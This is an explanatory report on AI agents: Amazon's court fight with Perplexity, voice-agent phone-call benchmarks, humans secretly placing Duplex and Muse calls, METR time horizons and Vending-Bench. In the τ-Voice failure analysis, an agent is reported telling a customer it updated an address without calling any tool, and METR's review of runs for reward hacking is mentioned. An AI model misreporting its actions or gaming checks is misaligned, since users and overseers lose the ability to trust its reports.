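The ruling addresses only what Amazon is likely to prove, not the final outcome. The court left open whether the same result would apply to an agent that has more autonomy or one whose servers contact a website directly. That could matter for agents like Operator, whose browser runs on OpenAI's computers rather than the customer's. The judges also said that Amazon remains free to enforce its terms of service.

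Amazon asked the appeals court to intervene again and lost on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). It then changed its approach and filed an amended complaint on September 21 that relies on contract law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that conflicted with what the company's own servers showed. The case is back in the district court, and no order bars Comet from Amazon's store.

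None of these rulings requires Amazon to allow agents on its site. Amazon began blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, the day before it filed the new complaint, after Meta declined to remove the store from the product. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the assistant can use passwords and payment methods from secure storage without seeing them. Customers who send Muse to Amazon now get a pop-up saying that an unauthorized AI agent violates the conditions they agreed to.

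## Agents that make phone calls

An agent can phone a business if it finds no booking form or the website blocks it. Google's assistant Gemini began making such calls free of charge for users in the United States in November 2026. The business records the result in its diary, which testers can't check, so in most published tests a simulated customer calls the agent instead, and the agent has access to a database that the testers control.

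### Why a call is harder than a chat

On the phone, unlike in a text chat, both parties can talk at once, so a voice agent has to keep deciding whether to speak, stop or carry on. People switch turns within a fraction of a second. Uberti and Malkani, two engineers at OpenAI, write that older voice systems left the timing to a small model called a turn detector. The agent cut the caller off when the detector signaled too early and seemed slow when it signaled too late.

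A phone agent can't tell from silence or sound alone when to speak or stop. A caller who goes quiet may be looking for an order number, and a caller who makes a noise may be agreeing, objecting, coughing or talking to someone else in the room. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-minute test call about exchanging a jigsaw puzzle. Google's Gemini Live began its greeting while the customer was still explaining the problem. When the customer later cut in with an answer, the agent stopped talking and then stayed silent for five seconds. It also replied "Sure, take your time" to a remark meant for somebody else, but it rightly kept talking when the customer murmured "mm-hmm".

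Mishearing matters most for names, e-mail addresses and order numbers, because the rest of the sentence gives no clue to the right letter or digit. A chat agent receives these exactly as the customer typed them. If a voice agent gets one character wrong, it may be unable to open the customer's record, and then it can't do anything else.

A chat agent can draft and check its whole answer before the customer sees it. A voice agent that waits that long leaves the line silent, so it may have to start a sentence before it has the facts to finish it. It can't take back what the other party has heard. A caller may also ask for a flight to New York and immediately change it to Boston, when the agent has already acted on the first request.

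### The tool call and the pause

Voice agents either chain together speech recognition, a text model and speech synthesis, or use a single speech-to-speech model. A chain can use any text model, and tool calls work as they do in a chat. But each stage waits for the one before it, and a recognition error passes straight into the tool call. A full-duplex speech-to-speech model can listen while it talks.

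In both designs, the agent pauses after a question such as "Has my order shipped?" while it calls a tool and waits for the result. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) timed this pause using 100 recordings of real people who hesitated, restarted and corrected themselves. The tools were simulated and replied at once, so the delay came from the agents.

| System | Tasks passed | Time to the answer | Spoke before the caller finished |
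|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 60% | 6.9 s | 13.5% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 54% | 4.3 s | 19.2% |
| Chain (Whisper, GPT-4o, speech synthesis) | 45% | 10.1 s | 33.0% |
| Ultravox | 41% | 8.4 s | 47.9% |

Gemini Live 3.1 typically called its tool after 2.2 seconds and stayed silent until it was almost ready to answer, but it never replied to 22 of the recordings. Ultravox usually spoke first, saying something like "Let me check on that," and called the tool only after six seconds. Callers who hear a filler sentence know the line isn't dead, but Ultravox often said its filler while people were still talking.

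Another model, xAI's Grok, called a tool before the caller had finished speaking 41.6% of the time. This saves time and does no harm when the tool only looks something up, but if the tool buys a ticket, the caller may have been about to correct the destination. When requests included a mid-sentence correction, GPT-Realtime passed 59% of them and the chain only 18%.

The chain's poor results may be due as much to GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as to the design. OpenAI has since combined the two approaches in GPT-Live-1. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), one model listens and speaks while a text model such as GPT-6 Astra does the harder reasoning and calls the tools. The conversation can continue while the text model works.

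### The same tasks by text and by telephone

Ray and colleagues, most of whom work at Sierra, wanted to know how much of a text agent's ability remains on the phone. They took 278 shop, airline and telecom tasks from τ²-bench and kept the tools, the policies and the part of the grading that compares final databases. The main change to the grading is that a model now checks whether the agent gave the customer the required facts, instead of a text search, because people can say a number aloud in several ways.

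GPT-4.1 writes the customer's words, including "um" and "uh", and a speech synthesizer reads them in one of seven voices. The software divides the call into 200-millisecond slices and passes sound in both directions during each slice, so both sides can talk at once. The voice services measure time by the audio they receive rather than by the clock, so the software can pause between slices while GPT-4.1 writes a reply. While the agent speaks, a model decides every two seconds whether the customer should interrupt or murmur agreement.

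Each agent took calls under two conditions. The clean calls had American accents and no noise or interruptions. The realistic calls added other accents, background traffic or chatter, muffled or missing sound, and about one sudden noise a minute, such as a dog's bark. Customers on these calls also coughed, interrupted and spoke to other people. Both conditions used telephone-quality audio, and the researchers told every agent to ask customers to spell names and e-mail addresses.

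The table gives pass@1, with the clean score before the realistic one for the voice agents.

| Agent | Shop | Airline | Telecom | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (text) | 81% | 83% | 90% | 85% |
| GPT-4.1 (text) | 76% | 53% | 34% | 54% |
| xAI (voice) | 48% / 39% | 46% / 36% | 58% / 40% | 51% / 38% |
| OpenAI (voice) | 71% / 45% | 48% / 40% | 28% / 21% | 49% / 35% |
| Google (voice) | 45% / 30% | 28% / 30% | 20% / 18% | 31% / 26% |

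Under realistic conditions, the voice agents scored only 30% to 45% as high as GPT-5. But GPT-5 reasons at length before it replies, while a voice agent has about a second. GPT-4.1 replies without that reasoning, and the best voice agent scored only three points below it on clean calls and 70% as high as GPT-4.1 on realistic ones. Much of the gap with GPT-5 probably comes from the lack of time to reason rather than from the telephone line, but the voice agents also run on different models, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of reasoning time.

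Two raters examined 91 failed calls. Of these, 43 were on tasks that text models had passed but most voice agents failed even on clean calls, and 48 were on tasks that most voice agents passed on clean calls but not on realistic ones. The raters blamed the agent for 77 of the failures and the simulated customer for 14. Logic errors caused 29 of the agents' failures and mishearing caused 26. In another 12, the agent made something up; one told a customer "I've updated your shipping address" without making any tool call. OpenAI now advises developers of voice agents to check which tools an agent ran and the resulting state of the application, as well as the transcript.

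Identifying the customer was the most common obstacle. Agents got names and e-mail addresses wrong even when customers spelled them out, and some stopped responding after several failed attempts.

Ray and colleagues added the difficulties to the shop calls one at a time to measure the effect of each. Accents lowered scores by 10 percentage points on average, interruptions and similar behavior by 7, and noise by 4. The effect of accents varied widely between companies, cutting xAI's score from 48% to 30% but Google's only from 45% to 44%. If real accents have the same effect, some customers would get much worse service than others. However, the accents came from a speech synthesizer, and the researchers call the result indicative.

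Chance may also explain part of it. xAI's agent scored 30% with accents alone and 39% with accents, noise and interruptions together. Ray and colleagues suggest the noise and interruptions partly compensated for the accents. It seems more likely that scores on 114 tasks vary by several points from one run to the next.

No agent handled every part of the conversation well. OpenAI's agent replied fastest and interrupted least, at 14 times per 100 customer turns, but it correctly ignored only 6% of the coughs, murmurs and asides. xAI's agent ignored 57% of them but interrupted 84 times per 100 turns.

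Real calls could be harder than these, because the simulated customers were more patient than real people, remembered everything and spoke only English, and the tools returned results instantly. But an assistant that calls a restaurant to book a table has one simple request and no airline policy to apply, so these scores don't predict how often it would succeed.

### Later results

Voice agents improved quickly during 2026. Sierra's *τ-voice*, a later post about the same benchmark, reports a best score of 30% for a model from August 2025 and 67% for one from April 2026. The later score was about 79% of what leading text models achieved. Most of the rise came from xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast, which can reason during a call. That supports the view that earlier voice agents mainly lacked time to think. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the same model scored 52.1% in a separate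 run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to BestHub's *First End‑to‑End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads*. It still came first in that run, more than 12 points ahead of the next model.

By the autumn, GPT-Live-1 had reached 84.7%, according to a figure from Sierra cited in *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). This matches GPT-5's score in text, so the gap that Ray and colleagues measured in March has nearly closed on these tasks. But text agents have also improved since GPT-5, and GPT-Live-1 gets its result partly by handing the work to a text model.

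He and colleagues then tested GPT-Live-1 and four other agents in 700 conversations where the user either changed a request while the tools were still running or interrupted the agent as it read out results. After a change of request, the best agent delivered every result still due in only 55% of cases. After interruptions, four of the five agents left out at least 23% of the information on average. If a user interrupts with a question while an agent is reading out five flights, and the agent then skips one, the database doesn't change, so τ-Voice's database comparison wouldn't catch the omission.

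Newer benchmarks are also harder. In *DUPLEXWORLD*, Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues (2026) wrote 156 scenarios set in banking, insurance, travel, healthcare, logistics and street navigation. They ran 144 of them several times on five commercial voice agents, for a total of 3,825 conversations. Grok Voice Think Fast did best, with a pass@1 of 49.0%. It left the records, or the pedestrian in navigation scenarios, in the right final state in 77.9% of conversations. A pass can also require the expected tool calls, a correct statement or refusal, or an efficient walking route, so grading only the final state would have made the agent look much better.

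In the navigation scenarios, the agent has a map and gives a simulated pedestrian spoken directions to an entrance, but it can't see which way the pedestrian is facing. The pedestrian keeps walking during the conversation, so "turn left" may no longer be correct by the time the pedestrian hears it.

Bhosale and colleagues point out that an agent that never acts would score almost perfectly at ignoring distractions and quite well at taking turns. High scores on these measures are therefore weak evidence of competence. *EVA-Bench* (2026) scores accuracy and the caller's experience separately, and according to Bhosale and colleagues, its main finding is that no system did well on both. *EVA-Bench* also checks automatically whether the simulated caller followed its instructions, which is useful because the simulated customers in τ²-bench made many mistakes.

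### From Duplex to Gemini

Companies were promoting automated calls well before these tests existed. In 2018, Google Research's *Google Duplex* presented recordings of a human-sounding voice booking a haircut and calling a restaurant. Google said the calls were between real businesses and a "fully automatic computer system". Duplex could handle only the few kinds of call for which Google had trained it. Google's later post *Duplex is getting smarter and making life a little easier* reported more than a million completed bookings.

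People had made some of those calls. Google had said in 2018 that a human operator could take over when Duplex got stuck, but not how often this happened. In May 2019, reporters at The New York Times used Duplex for four restaurant bookings and found that people had made three of the calls. A person called one Thai restaurant because Google didn't know whether it took reservations. The fully automated call went very well, and the waiter who answered said it was like talking to a real person. Google told the newspaper that a human began about 25% of Duplex calls and intervened in about 15% of the rest.

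Meta repeated the pattern in 2026. On September 16, its executives announced an expanded trial of phone calls by Muse, the company's AI assistant. Six days later, Koebler (2026) reported in the 404 Media article *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* that Meta was testing a version for employees in which call-center workers placed some of the calls. According to an internal message, the company had "added a human agent layer for calls to get completed". One tester learned only after the call that a person had made it, and employees worried about privacy and how users would react. Koebler could not establish how often people made the calls, and the internal message described a confidential product that Meta had not yet released.

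Google made calling available to a wider public two months later. In *Put Gemini to work for you*, Google vice president Woodward (2026) announced that Tasks in Gemini, the part of the assistant that carries out errands, was now free in six countries, with new features starting in the United States. Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026) summarizes an example he gave. He asked for an early Friday service appointment for the family's Honda. Gemini called the two nearest dealerships at the same time, waited on hold, booked a slot and put it in his calendar in under five minutes.

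Gemini's calls use a redesigned Duplex. The original needed many new examples for each type of business, but the new version works from a written description of the errand. According to GeekRadar's *Gemini can take a later table* (2026), the user first sees the number Gemini will call and the information it will share, and can add acceptable alternatives, such as a table at 7:30 instead of 7:00. Gemini hangs up and reports back if the business asks for something outside these instructions, and it can't pay or give out a card number by phone, so some of the most serious mistakes are prevented.

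Woodward's anecdote shows that the system can work, but doesn't establish how often it does. GeekRadar notes that Google's engineering post gives no booking success rate for noisy restaurants, where Duplex would have the most trouble hearing.

### What human help does to a capability claim

Google's 2019 figures show how much human help can raise a calling service's success rate. Out of 100 calls, people would have started 25 and stepped in on about 11 of the other 75, leaving about 64 for the software alone. If all 100 calls had led to bookings, the service's success rate would have been 100%, but the software would have made fewer than two thirds of the bookings on its own.

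A fair measure would divide the bookings made without human help by all requests, including those that went straight to a person. Counting only the calls that the software finished alone isn't enough, because the company chooses which calls to give it. If people handle the calls to restaurants with missing information, the software gets the easier ones, and its success rate doesn't show how well it would handle the rest.

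Whether a person or the software made a call matters to someone deciding if the agent can work unsupervised. It also matters to an investor, since human callers cost money on every call. A diner who only wants a table may not care. The summary and transcript that Muse gives a user would look much the same whether a person or the software spoke. A Meta researcher wrote that Muse had worked through a phone menu, waited on hold and resolved a problem with customer service, but without a record of who made that call, his account can't serve as evidence of what the software can do.

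Help from the user is easier to account for, because the user knows about it. Chen (2026), in *Pixel 11 Owners Get Gemini Business Calling*, describes a Google phone feature that shows a live transcript and lets the owner join the call at any time. The owner has to step in for payments and health information. A call with this kind of help isn't fully automatic either.

### What the other party has to be told

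Gemini begins each call by telling the business that an AI is calling. GeekRadar reports that it also says the line is recorded. Businesses can opt out in their Google profile or by asking during the call, according to *Google's Gemini Can Now Phone Businesses for You* (Faisal, 2026). These are Google's own practices, and US federal law requires less.

In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone services, ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" voices under a 1991 law against unwanted calls. Weeks earlier, a fake recording of President Biden's voice had been used to tell New Hampshire voters to stay home from a primary. Callers who use an AI-generated voice need consent before they call, except in emergencies and some other exempt cases. The consent requirement covers homes and mobile phones but not ordinary business landlines, so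 it doesn't stop an AI assistant from calling a restaurant's landline. It is less clear whether the assistant needs consent to call a hairdresser who takes bookings on a mobile phone.

FCC rules also require artificial-voice messages to identify who is responsible for the call, but the 2024 ruling doesn't require callers to say that the voice is artificial. The ruling has also had less authority since June 2025, when the Supreme Court decided that federal district courts don't have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the 1991 law.

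State laws can be stricter. Fortune (2019) reported that Google was keeping Duplex out of seven states while it worked to comply with state and local laws. *Your Next Caller Might Be an AI on Hold. Don't Hang Up* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that five of them (Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana and Nebraska) are still on Google's list of states where Gemini can't make calls.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026, directly requires disclosure. Companies that provide AI systems meant to talk to people must design them to make clear, by the start of the first interaction, that they are AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably attentive person. A voice like the one in Google's 2018 recordings would not qualify for that exception. Gemini calls only US numbers, so the duty currently matters more to companies whose voice agents answer calls from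 European customers.

Both sets of rules protect people who might mistake a machine for a person. A Muse user who believes that software is making a call when the request has gone to a call center would have to rely instead on privacy law and general rules against misleading consumers.

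## How long a task an agent can complete: METR's time horizon

Most of the errands and calls described so far would take a person a few minutes. METR studies how agents do as tasks get longer. It times skilled people on software tasks and runs agents on the same tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which its predicted chance of success drops to 50%. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that The New York Times has compared METR's chart of these horizons to Moore's law, the repeated doubling over decades of the number of transistors on a chip. They also say the chart helped start the campaign to slow down AI development.

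### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 version of its test, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A four-minute task might be finding a fact on Google, and a longer one might be training a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

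METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents. Typically, about four people attempt each task. METR drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a human time of two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate instead.

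The agents then attempt each task six times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR chooses a harness for each model beforehand, using a small, separate set of tasks. Afterward, software and human reviewers check the runs for reward hacking, and METR corrects the scores where necessary.

Finally, METR fits a curve to each agent's results. If p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, then

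log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. Doubling the task length adds 1 to log₂ t, so each doubling cuts the odds by the same proportion. More capable agents have a higher α, and a higher β means the odds fall faster as tasks get longer. Plotted against log₂ t, the probability of success follows an S-shaped logistic curve. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the odds of success are even, and the 80% horizon is the length at which they are four to one.

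On METR's original tasks, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. The 50% horizon is about two and a half doublings longer than the 80% horizon, so each doubling of task length cut GPT-5's odds of success by about 43%.

### A measure of difficulty, not running time

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours. It indicates how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent can work. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they look up less and often write code in one go. An agent could also run all night on a task that would take a person 20 minutes without raising its horizon.

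METR would count 1,000 one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, rather than a 1,000-hour task, because many people could work on them at once. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

METR's time horizon compares agents with people new to the project, such as new hires or freelancers. Someone who already knows the code would usually be faster, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

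A model may consistently succeed at some tasks of the length given by its 50% horizon and consistently fail at others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome. The figure would have been about 60% if the attempts had been independent, with the success probabilities given by METR's curve.

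### From minutes to a work week

In March 2025, METR reported that the longest time horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The table shows later measurements.

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
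| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The last row comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and the others come from METR's January figures. In March 2026, METR fixed a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

GPT-5's horizon is longer here than the original 2 hours 17 minutes because METR changed the tasks. In January it added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered that of the first GPT-4 by 35%. The change also made progress look faster, shortening the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR switched to different testing software at the same time, but its comparisons suggest that this affected the results much less.

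Horizons have nevertheless grown faster than forecasters expected. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed roughly 40 hours. By early March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

On November 20, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a work week. The time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows roughly tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold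 at the original rate.

### Work that a program can't check

These horizons are measured on tasks that can be checked automatically, which current models do relatively well on. Reinforcement learning has produced much of the recent progress in coding and math, where software can check answers. It is harder to use for tasks like choosing a research direction, where success is vaguely defined or takes a long time to confirm.

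METR therefore added tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes MIT Technology Review's report on two of them. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

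The models are improving at the first task, designing tests. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while the models of a year ago were "clearly below the bar". None of the designs was useful, so the bar must be lower than usefulness. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on tasks like these to stay hard to establish. A verbal rating also has no unit, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from it.

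METR had already found similar weaknesses in ordinary software work. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their scores dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result rather than using an automatic check. Code that passes its tests, for example, may still not be good enough to merge into a project. METR describes its own tasks as much cleaner than real paid work.

People dispute how much this matters in practice. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the difference is enormous. His figures imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes for real work at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. In his like-for-like comparison, METR-style estimates for the same models are 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' own.

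Those longer horizons are Naam's estimates, not METR's measurements. He derived them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, so any error in the conversion affects his ratios. An 80% horizon for real work also depends heavily on how many requests are impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of employees' requests were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% were impossible, it could never reach 80%, even on the shortest tasks. Naam's ratios may therefore exaggerate the gap in ability. They are still relevant to employees deciding what to delegate, because employees can't always tell in advance which requests are impossible.

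Outside software, horizons can be much longer or shorter. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A critic commenting at Transformer, an AI news site, doubts that the other fields provide independent support for the trend. The critic argues that many of the human completion times in those fields are also guesses, that the tasks are equally unrealistic, and that AI companies train their models for all of these benchmarks. In some fields, human time isn't a good guide to difficulty, and METR found only a weak link between the two in tasks that involve understanding video.

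### How small errors add up

Long tasks are hard partly because the agent has more chances to make a mistake. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and never repairs an error, it has about a 60% chance of completing ten steps (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Its chance falls to 36% for 20 steps and 0.6% for 100. To have a 50% chance of completing 100 steps, it would have to get each one right 99.3% of the time.

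The philosopher Toby Ord has applied this reasoning to time horizons. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon, h, is the half-life:

p = 2^(−t/h)

Solving for t gives t = h × log₂(1/p), the longest task an agent can do at a required success rate p. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the results are as follows.

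| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours |
| 80% | 13 hours |
| 90% | 6 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes |
| 99.9% | 3.5 minutes |

An agent that succeeds half the time at a week's work would therefore be dependable only for very short jobs. The last row shows the lowest accuracy that Rabanser and colleagues thought acceptable for unsupervised high-stakes work.

METR's published 80% horizons are even shorter than Ord's model predicts. The next table compares them for three models on METR's original tasks.

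| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by Ord's model | 80% horizon from METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 28 minutes | 20 minutes |

If the ratio between GPT-5's two horizons also held for an agent with a 40-hour horizon, that agent's 80% horizon would be about 7 hours instead of 13. But METR reads both horizons off the same curve, which has only two adjustable numbers, so the 80% horizon is not a fully independent estimate, as METR acknowledged in January 2026. Getting better at very hard tasks can even shorten an agent's 80% horizon, because the whole curve becomes flatter. Moss (2026) argues in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* that the published 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

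Near the middle of the range, the choice of curve makes little difference. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both METR's curve and an exponential decay curve to AI results on Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. The two curves ranked the models similarly and gave similar 50% horizons. The paper describes METR's curve as a convenient summary that does not explain why models fail, and exponential decay as a more specific hypothesis.

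The curves differ more at high success rates. For an agent with a 40-hour horizon, a curve as steep as GPT-5's would give a 99% horizon of about 9 minutes, compared with 35 minutes in Ord's model. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. It says measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at high success rates to follow the same kind of trend as the ones it publishes.

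### When agents repair their mistakes

The calculation for ten steps assumes that every mistake is final, but a programming agent can run its code, read the error message and try again. If an agent makes a mistake in 5% of its steps but repairs four out of five mistakes, only 1% of its steps end in a lasting mistake. This raises its chance of completing ten steps from 60% to 90%, and of completing 100 steps from 0.6% to 37%. If it learned to repair nine out of ten mistakes, the length of task it could complete half the time would double. Small improvements in noticing mistakes may therefore be one reason that horizons have grown so fast.

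Ord's model still works when an agent can fix its mistakes, as long as the chance of a fix stays the same throughout the task, because this only lengthens the half-life. The model fails when that chance varies. For example, a later test may reveal a bug from the first hour of a programming job while there is still time to fix it, so the risk of failure doesn't build up steadily. The risk can also grow faster than the model assumes if the agent misses an early mistake and builds on it. Some mistakes, such as a message sent to the wrong customer, can't be undone even if the agent notices them. Software tasks like METR's produce many error messages, so horizons measured on them may overstate how long a task agents can complete when they get less feedback.

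The results of repeated runs also fit poorly with a constant failure rate. If GPT-5's failures were random, its six attempts at a task of about two hours would all have the same outcome less than a tenth of the time, but they did on about two thirds of the tasks. Many of its failures must therefore have a consistent cause, such as a skill the model lacks or a mistake it makes every time. Giving each task its own failure rate would fit the results better, but task length would then no longer determine the chance of success.

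### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

The time horizons of the newest models are based on the least evidence. In the January version of the test, 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of those, and the other times are estimates. Doubling the number of long tasks lowered the upper limit of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But newer models soon solved most of the added tasks too. In May, when METR published a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The longer tasks in the November update address this problem, although their times are also estimates.

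METR's calculation also treats every human time as exact, even when it comes from a few attempts or a guess. When ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the confidence intervals for the horizons widened by 14%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

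METR counts only successful human attempts, which also affects the horizons. If two people finish a task in three hours and two others fail, the recorded time is three hours, which reflects only the two who finished. Taking failures into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR, however, thinks its human times are probably too long, because its contractors knew less about each task than a professional who does similar work every day.

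These errors affect the doubling time much less. It changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would also be twice as long, but the horizons would still double at the same rate. Even a tenfold error would shift the dates on the chart by only about two years at the original growth rate, or one year at the current rate.

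An error that affects long tasks more than short ones could change the doubling time. For example, METR may have assigned its strongest people to the hardest tasks. They would finish faster, so those tasks would look shorter and the chart would understate recent progress. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the necessary data.

### Where longer tasks are not harder

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a human needs for a task makes the task harder for an agent by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this in October 2026. They replaced the straight-line term log₂ t, where t is the human time, with a spline, a curve that can bend to fit the data. They used one spline for all 26 models and required only that difficulty never fall as human time rises.

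Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the time tasks take humans, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. To check that the spline was not just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted it to about four fifths of the task families and used it to predict results on the rest. It did better than the straight line on all 12 of their accuracy measures.

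The correction mainly affects models from around the time of GPT-4, whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes. The two methods give nearly the same horizons for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend.

Their method gives each model an ability score based on all the tasks, with no unit of time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the horizons they estimated with their own spline. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of general ability at these tasks than of how long a task each model can handle.

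METR had itself written in January that some kind of spline would be better. It had not used one partly because the 80% horizon had been something of an afterthought and because it wanted a method people could easily understand. It later tried giving each model a separate spline, which did not beat the simpler curve. Nguyen and Fithian think their version worked because all the models share one spline.

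The flat stretch also matters for predictions because the timed tasks only go up to about 30 hours, and nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising with task length at the same rate beyond that. If it levels off, time horizons could grow rapidly without much improvement in the models. If it rises faster, horizons could stop growing even as the models improve.

At the current rate, the 50% horizon would grow from one work week to about ten work weeks by late 2027. METR defends using an exponential trend because it fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and because METR had seen no sign of a slowdown. However, Moss found four reasonable models that fit METR's later data equally well but give very different forecasts.

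## Agents that run a shop for months

METR's tasks end when the agent hands in its work, but the work of running a shop continues day after day. Most of it is easy, such as answering an e-mail or refilling a shelf, so an agent that fails after several months has probably lost track of something rather than met a problem beyond its ability. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, built a simulated vending machine to measure this kind of failure and later gave agents real shops to run.

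### The simulation

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives each agent $500 and a vending machine with 12 slots, which costs $2 a day to operate. To get stock, the agent searches the web for wholesalers and e-mails them. GPT-4o writes the replies, using facts about the real companies. The goods reach a storeroom a few days after the agent orders them. A second agent, standing in for a human helper, moves them into the machine, sets the prices and collects the cash.

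The software uses a formula to simulate customers' purchases. GPT-4o assigns each product a reference price, a normal level of sales and a price elasticity, which is how sharply sales fall as the price rises. The software then adjusts sales for the weekday, season, weather and variety of products, and adds random noise.

A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and typically used about 25 million tokens. The model saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could save notes. Its score was its final net worth, which was its cash plus its unsold stock at wholesale prices. Each model had five runs. For comparison, one person with no prior knowledge of the task played for five hours.

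| | Average net worth | Worst run | Average units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 |
| Human (one attempt) | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet made far more than the person on average, but in at least one run it sold nothing at all.

### Collapse over a late delivery

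Most of the failures began when the agent told its helper to restock the machine before the goods had arrived. The agent gave this instruction on the morning of the delivery date the supplier expected, but the goods sometimes came later in the day. The helper then reported an error, which the agent could have resolved just by waiting or checking again.

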